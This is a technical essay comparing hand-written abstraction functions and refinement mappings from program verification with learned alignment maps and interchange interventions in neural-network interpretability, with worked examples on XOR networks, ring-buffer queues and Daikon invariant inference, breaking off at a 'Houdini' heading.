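# Hand-written abstraction functions, gradient-learned alignments and their identifiability

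## Maps between a system and a simpler description of it

An abstraction function maps each detailed state of a computing system to the simpler state it stands for. Researchers in program verification, who study how to prove programs correct, have used such functions since the early 1970s to connect the contents of a computer's memory to the objects in a program's specification. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, a newer field, try to recover the algorithms inside trained neural networks. They use a closely related function, called an alignment map, to connect the numbers inside a network to the variables of an algorithm that the network may be running.

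Both maps support a claim that a complicated system is, at a coarser level of detail, a particular simpler system. How strong the claim is depends partly on whether a different simpler system would have passed the same check.

### The commuting square

Suppose a programmer needs fractions in a language that has only whole numbers and decimals. The programmer can store each fraction as two integers, a numerator N and a denominator D. *Functional Semantics of Modules* (Gannon, Hamlet and Mills, 1984) works through this example. The pair of integers in memory is the concrete state, and the fraction the programmer has in mind is the abstract state. The abstraction function, which the paper calls a representation function, maps the pair (N, D) to the fraction N/D. It is many-to-one, since (2, 3) and (4, 6) both represent two thirds. A pair such as (2, 0) represents no fraction, and the condition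 that excludes it, D ≠ 0, is a representation invariant.

Their sample procedure raises a fraction to a whole-number power by multiplying numerators together and denominators together. Take the pair (4, 6) and the power 2. The procedure turns (4, 6) into (16, 36), and the abstraction function takes that pair to 4/9. Going the other way round, the abstraction function takes (4, 6) to 2/3 first, and squaring 2/3 in ordinary arithmetic also gives 4/9. With P for the procedure, m for the abstract operation and A for the abstraction function, the requirement is that for every meaningful concrete state s

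A(P(s)) = m(A(s)).

The diagram of this is a square, with the concrete states along the bottom, the abstract states along the top and A running up both sides. Two routes lead from the lower left corner to the upper right. If they always end in the same place, the square commutes, and anyone who uses the procedure can think about fractions and ignore the pairs. If the procedure instead added the numerators and added the denominators, the square would not commute, because 1/2 and 1/3 would give 2/5, while the correct sum is 5/6.

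Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, draw the same square for neural networks. The concrete states along the bottom are numbers inside the network, and the abstract states along the top are values of an algorithm's variables. A mapping is "consistent" when the square commutes.

### A network small enough to check by hand

A neural network consists of many small computing units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and passes the total through a simple non-linear function. The output is the unit's activation. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive totals unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0.

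A layer is a set of units that process the same inputs in parallel. Their activations form a list of numbers, or vector, which the next layer takes as input. Layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers.

XOR, or exclusive or, is the function of two bits that equals 1 when exactly one of them is 1. No single unit with a plain threshold can compute it, because no straight line separates the inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0) from (0, 0) and (1, 1). A network for XOR therefore has to compute something in between, and this makes it a convenient test case. Jurafsky and Martin (2024), in *Speech and Language Processing*, give a solution that they take from Goodfellow and colleagues, with two hidden units:

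h1 = max(0, x + y)
h2 = max(0, x + y − 1)
score = h1 − 2·h2

The network answers 1 if the score exceeds 0.5, and 0 otherwise. (In the textbook the output is one more ReLU unit, which gives the same four answers. The threshold also assigns an answer to scores that no ordinary input produces.)

| x | y | h1 | h2 | Score | Answer | h1 at least 1 (OR) | h2 = 1 (AND) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
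| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The last two columns give a proposed reading of the hidden layer. The activation h1 is at least 1 exactly when x OR y is true, and h2 equals 1 exactly when x AND y is true. So the network may implement a high-level algorithm, meaning a small causal model with named intermediate variables. This algorithm computes OR and AND, then answers 1 if OR is 1 and AND is 0. The reading is many-to-one, like the one for fractions, because the activations 1 and 2 in h1 both stand for OR = 1. The square commutes on every row, since running the first layer and then reading off the two variables gives the values that the algorithm computes directly from x and y.

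Agreement on the four rows doesn't establish that the network uses a hidden unit to produce its answers. For example, we could add a third hidden unit, h3, with the same formula as h2 but a weight of 0 in the score. Its activation would equal AND on every input, so the reading "the network stores AND in h3" would pass the same comparison, even though h3 would have no effect on any answer.

### Interventions

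One can detect the idle unit only by changing something and observing the result. In an intervention, the experimenter runs a model with an internal variable fixed at a chosen value instead of the one the model would have computed. In an interchange intervention, the chosen value comes from running the same model on another input, called the source input. The model then processes a base input with one internal part set to the value it had on the source input.

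Suppose the base is (0, 1), the source is (1, 1), and the part is h2, which supposedly represents AND. On the base, h1 is 1, and the experimenter changes h2 from 0 to 1, its value on the source. The score becomes 1 − 2·1 = −1, so the network outputs 0. The matching intervention on the algorithm keeps OR = 1 from the base and takes AND = 1 from the source, so the algorithm also outputs 0. But the intervention has put the network in a state it never reaches on its own, since no row of the table has both h1 = 1 and h2 = 1.

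The same exchange on h3 leaves the score at 1 and the answer at 1, where the algorithm calls for 0.

Interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA, turns such comparisons into a score. In the formal definition that Méloux and colleagues adapt from earlier work, the IIA of one high-level variable is the share of all pairs of base b and source s for which the network and the algorithm give the same output after the exchange:

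IIA = (number of pairs (b, s) on which the outputs agree) / (number of all pairs (b, s)).

The four inputs make 16 pairs, and the IIA is 16/16 both for AND at h2 and for OR at h1. Every pair passes because the score cannot rise above 0 when h2 is 1, as h1 never exceeds 2. When h2 is 0, the score equals h1, which passes the threshold exactly when it is at least 1. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) defines IIA for several variables at once, each with its own source. With two sources, the XOR network has 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 combinations and passes all of them.

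The idle unit h3 has an IIA of about 0.69. In 11 of the 16 pairs, exchanging AND does not change the algorithm's answer, so a unit that affects nothing agrees with the algorithm in those 11. An intermediate IIA can therefore come from a part of the network that plays no role. When a network has too many possible inputs to run every pair, researchers estimate IIA from a random sample.

Behind the score stands a stricter relation, causal abstraction, which holds between a network and a high-level algorithm when corresponding interventions on the two have corresponding effects. Geiger and colleagues write it as an equation. Let L be the network, H the algorithm and τ the map from the network's values to the algorithm's. Then for every input x and every intervention that sets internal variables I to values i,

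τ(L with I set to i, run on x) = H with τ(I set to i), run on τ(x).

This is the commuting square once more, with interventions added to ordinary runs.

### Variables that no single unit holds

In the XOR network, each variable has its own unit. Trained networks often spread a variable over many units, and we need two ideas from geometry to describe this.

The activations of a layer with n units are the coordinates of a point in n-dimensional space. A linear subspace is a flat piece of that space through the origin, such as a line or a plane. Examples include the axis of a single unit and the diagonal along which two units' activations rise together.

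A rotation turns the whole space about the origin and preserves all distances and angles. It loses no information, because the opposite rotation restores every point. One can also think of it as choosing new perpendicular axes for the same points, so a value that was spread over several units may lie along a single new axis.

Geiger and colleagues show the effect with a network for AND. Its inputs p and q are 0 or 1, and its two hidden activations are the inputs rotated by 20 degrees: h1 = 0.94p − 0.34q and h2 = 0.34p + 0.94q. The network outputs "true" when h1 + h2 exceeds 1.8, which happens only for p = q = 1. The hypothesis is that the network stores p in one place and q in another and then combines them. To test whether h1 stores p, the experimenter runs the network on the base input (0, 1) but replaces h1 with its value from the source input (1, 1). This gives h1 = 0.60 and h2 = 0.94,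 which sum to 1.54, so the network outputs "false". The same exchange in the hypothesized algorithm gives p = q = 1 and the output "true", so the test fails. If the experimenter first rotates the hidden layer by −20 degrees, the new coordinates are exactly p and q. Exchanging the first coordinate then gives (1, 1), and rotating back gives h1 = 0.60 and h2 = 1.28, which sum to 1.88. The network now outputs "true", as the algorithm does, which shows that the first test failed because h1 mixes p and q.

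The rotation in this example is an alignment map, which is an invertible function on a layer's activations whose output is divided into parts, one for each high-level variable. There may also be a leftover part that belongs to no variable and keeps its base value during the exchange.

### Identifiability

If a rotation can rescue a failed hypothesis, how many others could some choice of map rescue? Statisticians have long called the general problem identifiability. A lecture from the University of Toronto illustrates it with a regression in which the explanatory variable is measured with error. The unknowns are the slope β, the variance φ of the true explanatory variable, the variance ω of the measurement error and the variance ψ of the remaining noise. The data follow a normal distribution with mean zero that depends on these four unknowns only through three quantities: φ + ω, βφ and β²φ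 + ψ. Different values of the unknowns can therefore produce the same distribution.

| | β | φ | ω | ψ | φ + ω | βφ | β²φ + ψ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Setting 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 5 |

The slope in one setting is twice the slope in the other, yet both produce the same distribution of data, so a larger sample cannot distinguish them. Dufour and Hsiao (2006), in *Identification*, call such settings observationally equivalent, and a model is identifiable if no two distinct settings in it are observationally equivalent. A single quantity can be identifiable even when the model as a whole is not. Here the product βφ equals 2 in every setting that fits the data, but the data do not determine β itself. Outside knowledge can also resolve the ambiguity. Someone who knew from the instrument's manual that ω = 2 could work out the other three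 unknowns.

An algorithm is not a numerical parameter, so the definition of identifiability must be extended before it applies to networks. In *A general theory of identification*, Basse and Bojinov (2020) ask whether only parameters can be identified and whether identification requires a statistical model. Méloux and colleagues take the term from Rothenberg's *Identification in Parametric Models* (1971), which deals with models that have finitely many parameters, and extend it by analogy. In their version, the candidates are explanations, each consisting of an algorithm and a map, and the data are the results of whatever test the field accepts. An explanation is identifiable if it is the only one that passes. Some differences between candidates are harmless, so Méloux and colleagues do not count two explanations as rivals when they differ only in having the labels 0 and 1 swapped.

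### Which algorithm, and where

An explanation of a network can be wrong about which algorithm the network implements, or it can be right about the algorithm but wrong about where in the network its variables are. The XOR network is simple enough to show both errors.

XOR can be computed as "OR but not AND", or by computing "x and not y" and "y and not x" and answering 1 if either holds. Both methods give the right answer on all four inputs, so behaviour alone cannot distinguish them, but the hidden layer rules out the second. Jurafsky and Martin point out that the inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0) produce the same hidden values, h1 = 1 and h2 = 0. The second method needs variables that differ on those two inputs, and any function of h1 and h2 has the same value on both.

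AND can be read from two places, one of which is h1, because h1 equals 2 exactly when both inputs are 1. Replacing h1 in the base (0, 1) with its value from the source (1, 1) gives h1 = 2 and h2 = 0, with a score of 2 and an answer of 1. If h1 played the role of AND in the algorithm, the answer would be 0. So h1 carries the information, but the network does not use it as the algorithm requires.

A few lines of arithmetic ruled out these two rivals, but tests of this kind can leave more than one candidate. In small networks trained on XOR, Méloux and colleagues found that incompatible algorithms reached an IIA of 1, as did the same algorithm at several different locations.

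Program verifiers rarely meet this difficulty, because of the order in which they work. In the method that goes back to Hoare's *Proof of Correctness of Data Representations* (1972), the designer decides what the data will mean, writes down the abstraction function, and then proves that the code respects it. Gannon and colleagues prove that a module is correct if some abstraction function leaves the language's built-in types unchanged and makes the square of every operation commute. The existence of a second such function would not make the program less correct, since the specification was settled beforehand and the proof only had to connect the code to it.

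In a trained network, nobody chose the representation, and the algorithm is unknown. Geiger and colleagues hold the network and a candidate algorithm fixed and use gradient descent, a method of repeated small corrections, to adjust the rotation between them until interchange interventions produce the results the algorithm predicts. Success shows that a good map to that algorithm exists, but whether we can conclude that the network runs that algorithm rather than another depends on how many other algorithms also have a good map.

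## Abstraction functions written by hand

Hoare called his 1972 paper on proving data representations correct "little more than my belated understanding and formalisation" of work by others.

*Data Refinement Refined*, by He, Hoare and Sanders, restates the method in terms of data types. A data type is a set of values and the operations a program may perform on them. The program can inspect or change a value only by calling these operations, so it never depends on how the computer stores the value. The designer reasons about the abstract type, and the computer runs the concrete type. The concrete type refines the abstract type if a program can always use it in place of the abstract type.

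To prove refinement, the designer writes a representation invariant and an abstraction function A. Three obligations follow:

- Initialisation produces a concrete state that satisfies the invariant and stands for the initial abstract state.
- Each operation, started in a state that satisfies the invariant, ends in a state that satisfies it.
- The square for each operation commutes, A(P(s)) = m(A(s)), and the operation returns the same result as its abstract counterpart.

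Programmers often write the invariant and the function as comments in ordinary code. The University of Washington course notes *abstraction functions and rep invariants* show a class that stores a line as four integers. Its invariant requires the line's two end points to differ, and its abstraction function maps the integers to the line between those points. In Hoare's method a person supplies the invariants, though software can also infer candidates from recorded executions.

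### A queue in four cells

A queue returns items in the order they arrived. Programmers often store a queue in a ring buffer, a fixed row of cells in which the first cell follows the last. In a ring buffer with four cells, numbered 0 to 3, the integer head gives the cell of the oldest item, and the integer count gives the number of items.

Suppose head is 3, count is 2 and the cells contain [b, _, _, a], where an underscore marks a cell whose content does not matter. The oldest item is a, in cell 3. The position after cell 3 is cell 0, which contains b, so this concrete state stands for the queue a, b.

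To add an item, the code writes it in cell (head + count) mod 4, where "mod 4" means the remainder after division by 4, and increases count by 1. If the program adds c, head + count is 5 and 5 mod 4 = 1, so c goes into cell 1. The cells become [b, c, _, a], and the state now stands for a, b, c.

The specification describes a queue of at most four items. Adding puts an item at the end, or reports "full" and changes nothing if there are already four. Removing takes away the first item and returns it, or reports "empty" and changes nothing if there is none. The invariant requires head to lie between 0 and 3 and count between 0 and 4. The abstraction function lists count items, starting at head and wrapping round:

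A(head, count, cells) = cells[head], cells[(head + 1) mod 4], …, cells[(head + count − 1) mod 4].

The proof is short. Initialisation sets head and count to 0, which satisfies the invariant and represents the empty queue. If the buffer is full, adding an item reports "full" in both versions. Otherwise count is below 4, so the new item goes into an unused cell. The old items stay in place, the new one comes last in the list, and count is still at most 4. Removing from a non-empty buffer returns cells[head], which is by definition the first item of the queue. The code then moves head one place on and reduces count by 1, so the list now starts with the item that was second.

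A mistake in the code makes some step of the proof impossible. Suppose the programmer forgot to check for a full buffer, and the program adds e when head is 3, count is 4 and the cells contain [b, c, d, a]. The code writes e in cell (3 + 4) mod 4 = 3, overwriting a, and sets count to 5. The proof fails at the step that requires the receiving cell to be free.

Many concrete states can represent the same queue. With head 0, count 2 and cells [a, b, _, _], the buffer again represents a, b. Adding c gives [a, b, c, _], which differs in every cell from [b, c, _, a] with head 3, but both states represent a, b, c. The unused cells may also still hold earlier items. If a cell can hold any of ten values, the queue a, b has 4 × 10 × 10 = 400 representations, one for each combination of head position and contents of the two unused cells.

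### From single operations to whole programs

The designer checks each operation once, while a program may call the operations thousands of times. He and Hoare (1990), in *Data Refinement in a Categorical Setting*, explain why the check carries over. For two operations in a row, the commuting rule applies twice:

A(P2(P1(s))) = m2(A(P1(s))) = m2(m1(A(s))).

Each application of a commuting square moves A past one more operation, so by induction the argument covers a sequence of any length. Two commuting squares, one for adding and one for removing, are therefore enough to prove the result for every program made up of calls to the queue.

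He and Hoare consider the typed lambda calculus, a language in which programs can take other programs as arguments. In this richer language, the commuting rule for the basic operations no longer guarantees the result for all programs, so the designer has to prove a stronger relation between the two types.

### Refinement mappings

Abadi and Lamport (1988), in *The Existence of Refinement Mappings*, extend the abstraction function to systems such as operating systems and communication protocols. Unlike a call to a queue, which finishes and returns a result, such a system keeps running, often with several processes acting at once, so its specification has to describe whole histories.

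A behaviour can be represented as an infinite sequence of states, each with an externally visible part and an internal part. A lower-level specification S1 implements a higher-level specification S2 if S2 permits every visible behaviour that S1 permits. Their internal states may be entirely different.

A specification contains a state machine, which gives the initial states and the permitted steps, and a supplementary property, which usually requires something to happen eventually. For a queue, the state machine ensures that items come out in the right order, and the supplementary property might require that an attempt to remove an item from a non-empty queue eventually finishes. Two behaviours count as the same if they differ only in stuttering steps, which change nothing.

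A refinement mapping is a function f from the states of S1 to the states of S2 that meets four conditions:

1. It leaves the visible part of every state unchanged.
2. It takes initial states of S1 to initial states of S2.
3. If S1 permits a step from s to t, then S2 permits a step from f(s) to f(t), or f(s) and f(t) are equal.
4. It takes every behaviour that S1 permits to one that satisfies the supplementary property of S2.

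For the ring buffer, the internal state consists of head, count and the cells, and f applies A to them. The first three conditions make a mapping practical because they concern only single states and pairs of states. Without a mapping, the designer would have to find a matching internal history for each infinite behaviour of S1, and each state in that history could depend on the whole behaviour.

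The step condition need only hold for reachable states, which are those that can occur when the system runs. *Prophecy Made Simple* (Lamport and Merz, 2020) gives an example where this is easy to overlook. The lower-level specification stores the sequence of all integers received so far and outputs their average, while the higher-level one stores only a sum and a count. The natural mapping takes the sum and length of the sequence, with an adjustment while an input awaits its output. The step condition cannot be proved for a state in which the sequence contains the marker "ready" in place of a number, because such a sequence has no defined sum. The proof therefore needs an invariant showing that the system never reaches that state.

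### When no mapping exists

If a refinement mapping exists, S1 implements S2. The converse is false; as Merz (2017) writes in *Revisiting Auxiliary Variables*, "refinement mappings alone are incomplete".

Lamport and Merz (2017) give a simple example in *Auxiliary Variables in TLA+*. A user sends integers to a server one at a time. The server answers "Hi" if the integer is the largest so far, "Lo" if it is the smallest, "Both" if it is both and "None" if it is neither. One specification stores the set of all inputs, and another stores only the smallest and the largest.

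| Input | Answer | Set of all inputs | Smallest, largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Both | {5} | 5, 5 |
| 2 | Lo | {2, 5} | 2, 5 |
| 9 | Hi | {2, 5, 9} | 2, 9 |
| 4 | None | {2, 4, 5, 9} | 2, 9 |

The two specifications give the same answers to every sequence of inputs, so each implements the other. A mapping from the first to the second is easy to write, since it takes a set to its smallest and largest members. (For the empty set, it gives plus and minus infinity.)

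No mapping exists in the other direction. The server that stores the extremes is in the same state after the inputs 2 and 9 as after the inputs 2, 5 and 9. In both cases it has the values 2 and 9 and has just answered "Hi". The other specification would contain {2, 9} in the first case and {2, 5, 9} in the second, and a function cannot map one state to two sets.

The remedy is to add an auxiliary variable, which is used only for the proof and doesn't change the program's visible behaviour. Lamport and Merz add a history variable h, which starts as the empty set and gains each input when the server answers. Nothing else in the program depends on h, so the answers stay the same and the software that runs doesn't need to contain it. The mapping from the enlarged state is now trivial, because h is the required set.

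Lamport and Merz argue that information about the past sometimes makes a higher-level specification simpler, even if the implementation can do without that information. They acknowledge that one might fault the specification for storing it.

A history variable cannot help if S2 makes a choice earlier than S1 does. In another example by Lamport and Merz, a program repeatedly sends an arbitrary integer and then receives it. The lower-level specification chooses the integer when sending it, while the higher-level one chooses it beforehand and stores it in an internal variable z. Before a send, the lower-level program's present and past states don't determine the value of z.

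A prophecy variable p supplies the missing value, which is the next integer the program will send. Its initial value is an arbitrary integer, the program may send only the value of p, and each send gives p a new arbitrary value. Every original behaviour is still possible because some sequence of values of p matches it. Before a send, the mapping sets z to p.

History variables were already familiar by the mid-1980s. Lamport recalls that, during his work with Abadi on their joint theorem, his colleague Jim Saxe found a simple case that history variables could not handle, and Lamport introduced prophecy variables in response.

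The need also arises in realistic programs. The later paper by Lamport and Merz discusses an algorithm by Afek and colleagues in which several writers update registers while a reader tries to take a consistent snapshot of them. In a simplified version, the reader reads all the registers repeatedly until two successive passes agree. The specification, however, has the reader take the whole snapshot at a single instant.

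Suppose a writer changes its register just after the reader has read it for the second time. If no other process writes, the second pass matches the first and the reader returns the old value, so the snapshot must come before the write. But if another writer changes a register that the reader has yet to reach, the reader makes two more passes and returns the new value, so the snapshot must come after the write. A mapping has to place the snapshot before or after the write when the execution has not yet determined which is correct.

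Abadi and Lamport's original prophecy variables were hard to use. Lamport and Merz report that they never managed to define one for a realistic example. Their newer prophecy variables predict which of a set of possible actions will come next, and can hold many such predictions at once.

A difference in speed can also rule out a mapping. Abadi and Lamport consider two clocks that display hours and minutes and keep the seconds internally. One advances by ten seconds per step and the other by one second. Between changes of the display, the ten-second clock takes five internal steps and the one-second clock takes 59. A mapping turns each step of the first clock into at most one step of the second, so it cannot produce 59 steps from five. The proof can again use an auxiliary variable, this time to add steps in which nothing else changes.

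### The theorem of Abadi and Lamport

Abadi and Lamport prove that these remedies are enough under three conditions. If S1 implements S2 and the conditions hold, then one can add a history variable and then a prophecy variable to S1 and obtain an equivalent specification with a refinement mapping to S2. (Their prophecy variables can also add stuttering steps, so the theorem needs no separate device for speed.)

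The lower-level specification S1 must be machine closed, meaning that its supplementary property does not rule out any finite sequence of steps that its state machine permits. Otherwise, the state machine could permit every step and leave all the restrictions to the supplementary property. A refinement mapping would then have to turn arbitrary steps into permitted steps of S2. Adding auxiliary variables would not help, because they extend only the state machine.

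The higher-level specification S2 must have finite invisible nondeterminism, meaning that any finite stretch of visible behaviour leaves only finitely many possibilities for what happened internally. Suppose S2 displays 0, 1, 2 and so on until a hidden countdown, which can start at any natural number, reaches 0. S1 has no countdown, but its supplementary property requires the display to stop eventually, so both specifications permit the same visible behaviours. A mapping would need a prophecy variable to predict the countdown's starting value, which could be any of infinitely many numbers.

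Abadi and Lamport allow a prophecy variable only finitely many values for each state, because allowing infinitely many can change the system's behaviour. For example, suppose a counter may stop at any time or run forever. If an added prophecy variable holds a natural number that limits how many steps remain, the counter must eventually stop and can no longer run forever.

The higher-level specification, S2, must also be internally continuous. This means that if S2 forbids a complete behaviour, the violation can be detected from the behaviour's visible part, which may be infinite, and some finite portion of the whole. Suppose S2 displays an increasing count and keeps an internal flag, fixed at the start, that is true if the count will stop and false if it will go on forever. An endless count with the flag set to true violates S2. But S2 permits the same visible count when the flag is false,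 and any finite portion with the flag set to true could belong to a count that stops later. If S1 has the same visible behaviours but no flag, Abadi and Lamport show that no combination of their kinds of history and prophecy variables produces a mapping. S2 is always internally continuous if it specifies only a safety property, which requires that something bad never happens.

In their proof, the history variable stores everything S1 has done so far, and the prophecy variable stores a finite run of S2 with the same visible part. The mapping returns the last state of that stored run, so unlike the mapping for the ring buffer, it does not interpret the memory of S1.

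The conditions on S1 and S2 are not essential. Lamport and Merz sketch a proof, based on work by Hesselink, that a mapping always exists once suitable auxiliary variables are added, provided the language for writing those variables is expressive enough. Their construction records a guess, made at the start, of the entire behaviour of S1, and counts the steps taken so far. For each guess, they choose a matching behaviour of S2, and the mapping returns the corresponding state. They do not recommend this in practice, describing it as "a state-based veneer over a behavioral proof", which gives up the advantage of reasoning about one state or one step at a time.

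### Relations in place of functions

Another response to a missing mapping is to let one concrete state correspond to several abstract states. To do this, He and colleagues replace the abstraction function with a relation called a simulation, which comes in two forms.

A downwards simulation, now usually called a forward simulation, starts from any abstract state a that corresponds to a concrete state c. If a concrete operation can lead from c to c′, the abstract operation must be able to lead from a to some a′ that corresponds to c′. An upwards or backward simulation starts from the end of the step. If the concrete operation can lead from c to c′, then for every a′ that corresponds to c′, the abstract operation must be able to reach a′ from some a that corresponds to c. Both forms have further conditions on how a program starts and finishes.

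A forward simulation can do the work of the history variable in the example with the extremes. Relate the pair 2, 9 to every set of integers whose smallest member is 2 and whose largest is 9. There are 64 of these, because each of the six integers in between may be present or absent. If a new input arrives, adding it to any of the 64 sets gives a set with the right new extremes, so the relation survives the step. (This application is the author's own.)

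He and colleagues prove that a forward or a backward simulation is enough to establish refinement, and that every refinement can be proved by combining the two. If the concrete type refines the abstract one, they can construct a deterministic type in between, with a backward simulation on one side and a forward simulation on the other. For abstract types in a certain canonical form, forward simulation alone is enough. Like prophecy variables, backward simulations allow for choices that are made earlier in the specification than in the implementation.

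### Whether the map is unique

More than one abstraction function may pass every obligation. The designer has no reason to look for the others, but anyone who wants to know what a memory state really represents does. Whether others exist depends on full abstraction, a property considered desirable in the Vienna Development Method, an early system for developing programs from specifications. Full abstraction means that for any two distinct abstract states, some sequence of operations gives different results. The bounded queue has this property because removing its items one by one reveals its whole content.

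The following proof is the author's own. If all operations are deterministic and the specification is fully abstract, two functions A and B that both pass the obligations must agree on every reachable concrete state. Suppose they disagree on some reachable concrete state s. By full abstraction, some sequence of operations gives different results when it starts from A(s) and from B(s). Because A and B both pass, the results of running that sequence on s must match those from A(s) and those from B(s). This is impossible, because the program returns only one list of results.

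For example, the cells [b, _, _, a], with head 3 and count 2, must be read as the queue a, b, because removing two items returns a and then b. The abstraction function can be chosen arbitrarily only for states that never occur, such as one with a count of 7.

If the specification contains redundant state, more than one abstraction function may satisfy the obligations. Suppose the specification of the queue also includes a colour, red or blue, which is chosen freely at initialisation and which no operation changes or reports. One abstraction function could assign red to every reachable state of the buffer and another could assign blue, and both would satisfy the obligations.

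Redundancy does not always have this effect. If the specification fixed the initial colour as red, the obligations would force red on the first concrete state and then, one operation at a time, on every later one. The map would be unique even though nothing in the buffer would correspond to the colour, so uniqueness does not show that the memory stores everything the map assigns to it. The same step-by-step argument shows that the function is unique on reachable states for any deterministic specification with a single initial state, even without full abstraction.

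All of this assumes a given specification, but one program can have valid maps to several. A server that stores the set of all its inputs has an obvious map to the specification with the set, and the map described earlier relates it to the specification with the extremes. Both proofs are correct, although the two specifications describe different ways of computing the answers.

Full abstraction would favour the extremes, because {2, 9} and {2, 5, 9} lead to the same answers from then on. But full abstraction depends only on the answers, so it would favour the extremes whichever of the two methods the server used.

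### A map that reruns the specification

The construction below shows how little the existence of a map implies for deterministic specifications. It is this report's simplification of the idea in Abadi and Lamport's proof, and it ignores supplementary properties and differences in speed.

Let S2 have one initial state, and let its current state and the next input determine both its answer and its next state. Let S1 be any program that accepts the same inputs. Add a history variable h that lists the inputs so far, in order. Then define the internal part of the mapping as follows:

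f(s, h) = the state that S2 reaches from its initial state after the inputs in h.

The concrete state s appears on the left, but the right side does not depend on it. Before any input, h is empty and f gives the initial state of S2. When another input arrives, h grows by one item and f moves to the state that S2 would enter next. The conditions on the initial state and on transitions therefore hold whatever S1 does internally. The remaining condition, on the visible part, holds exactly when S1 gives the same answers as S2.

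Once history variables are allowed, a map from S1 to a deterministic specification S2 exists exactly when their visible behaviour agrees. If there is a map, S1 with the history variable implements S2, and adding the variable does not change S1's answers. Knowing that a map exists therefore adds nothing to knowing that the visible behaviour agrees. A theorem about unrestricted alignment maps leads to a similar difficulty for neural networks.

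In program verification, any valid abstraction function is enough to prove that the program behaves as specified. The choice of function affects the length of the proof, and a good one reduces a claim about all possible behaviours to a few checks on single steps.

A map without auxiliary variables shows that the program's own variables contain enough information to recover the abstract state at every moment. The abstraction function for the ring buffer, for example, computes the queue from head, count and the cells. The map that reruns the specification does not show this, because it would pass even if nobody knew where the program stored anything.

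Yet information can be present without being used, like the copy of AND in the idle hidden unit of the XOR network. Suppose a server actually keeps h, the set of all inputs, in memory, but computes every answer from the smallest and largest values. (This example is also the author's own.) Mapping h to the set in the specification satisfies every proof obligation without any auxiliary variable. The proof establishes the server's behaviour, but it would be wrong to conclude that the server finds its answers by searching the set.

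An intervention can expose the difference. Suppose an experimenter replaces the stored set {2, 9} with {2, 9, 20} after the inputs 2 and 9, then sends 15. The algorithm that searches the set would return "None", because 20 is larger than 15. The server still has 9 stored as its largest value, so it returns "Hi". A refinement proof does not cover this state, since the server cannot reach it on its own, but a claim about which algorithm the server runs has to account for it.

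## Invariants guessed from execution traces

In Hoare's method, someone has to think of an invariant before anyone can prove it. Most programs come without written invariants, so since about 2000 researchers have built software that guesses them, often from records of the program's runs.

An invariant guessed from execution traces can be a representation invariant or any other condition that holds every time a program reaches a given point, such as the start of a loop.

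### Daikon

*Dynamically Discovering Likely Program Invariants to Support Program Evolution* (Ernst, Cockrell and colleagues, 2001) presents a tool called Daikon. Daikon first instruments the program by inserting code that writes the values of variables to a file. This code goes at the entry and exit of each procedure and, if the user wishes, at the head of each loop. The user then runs the program on a set of tests, and each visit to one of these points adds a sample to the file. Daikon also computes values that the program may not store, such as the length or sum of an array, and treats them as further variables.

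The guesses come from a fixed list of forms, or grammar. For a single number x, the forms include x = a, x ≠ 0, a ≤ x ≤ b and "x leaves remainder a on division by b". For two numbers, they include y = ax + b, x < y, and any of the single-number forms applied to x + y or x − y. For arrays, they include "the elements are in increasing order". *The Daikon system for dynamic detection of likely invariants* (Ernst, Perkins and colleagues, 2007) describes a list that had grown to 75 forms, to which users could add their own.

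Daikon applies each form to every suitable combination of variables and works out the constants from the samples. It drops a candidate as soon as a sample violates it, so checking most false candidates takes little time.

Suppose a test adds a and b to the four-cell ring buffer, removes one item, adds c and removes the remaining two. (The test is invented.) The samples are:

| After | head | count | head + count |
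|---|---|---|---|
| Initialisation | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Add a | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Add b | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Remove | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Add c | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Remove | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Remove | 3 | 0 | 3 |

The candidate head = 0 fails at the first removal, and head ≤ count fails at the second. The remaining candidates include 0 ≤ head ≤ 3, which is true of the buffer in general, and two false properties, count ≤ 2 and head + count ≤ 3. If head + count ≤ 3 were always true, cell 3 would never hold an item. This property fits the samples only because the test stored three items in all.

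Four more additions remove both false properties. The first puts an item in cell 3 and makes head + count equal to 4, and the third raises count to 3. After the fourth, the tightest limits that fit all eleven samples are 0 ≤ head ≤ 3 and 0 ≤ count ≤ 4, which are the invariant the designer wrote by hand.

Daikon also filters the survivors by estimating how easily each could have arisen by chance. Suppose the values of x fall in a range of r whole numbers that includes 0, but x is never 0 in s samples. If all r values were equally likely, the probability of this would be

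(1 − 1/r)^s.

Daikon reports x ≠ 0 only if the probability that it holds by coincidence is below a limit that the user sets. With r = 10 and a limit of 0.01, it needs 44 samples. Ernst and colleagues used 0.01 in their experiments but recommend a much smaller limit in practice, because Daikon may test millions of candidates. If a million candidates each had a 1 per cent chance of passing by coincidence, about 10,000 would pass.

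The filter helps with small samples but does little about unrepresentative tests. Ernst and colleagues ran a textbook program that sums an array on 100 random arrays of 7 to 13 elements. Daikon found all the invariants in the textbook's specification, plus one that the specification omitted but that the program's correctness depends on. It also reported that the array's length is always between 7 and 13. It no longer reported this property when they ran the program on another 100 arrays, with lengths drawn from an exponential distribution.

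A guessed invariant can be informative even when it is weaker than expected. Two programmers extending an undocumented 563-line program believed that one index was always less than another, but Daikon reported only that it was less than or equal to the other. When they looked up the cases where the indices were equal, they found that the program sometimes wrote past the end of an array. The error had apparently gone unnoticed despite a suite of 5,542 tests.

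A surviving guess describes only the tested runs. Checking whether it holds on every run requires a tool that reasons about the program text. Ernst and colleagues passed Daikon's guesses to ESC/Java, a checker for Java programs, which could prove over 95 per cent of them. The guesses included over 90 per cent of the properties that the verification needed. Ne Win, Ernst and colleagues (2004) divide the work in the same way in *Using Simulated Execution in Verifying Distributed Algorithms*. Running an algorithm exposes simple errors quickly, but only the theorem prover can show that the algorithm is correct.

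### Houdini

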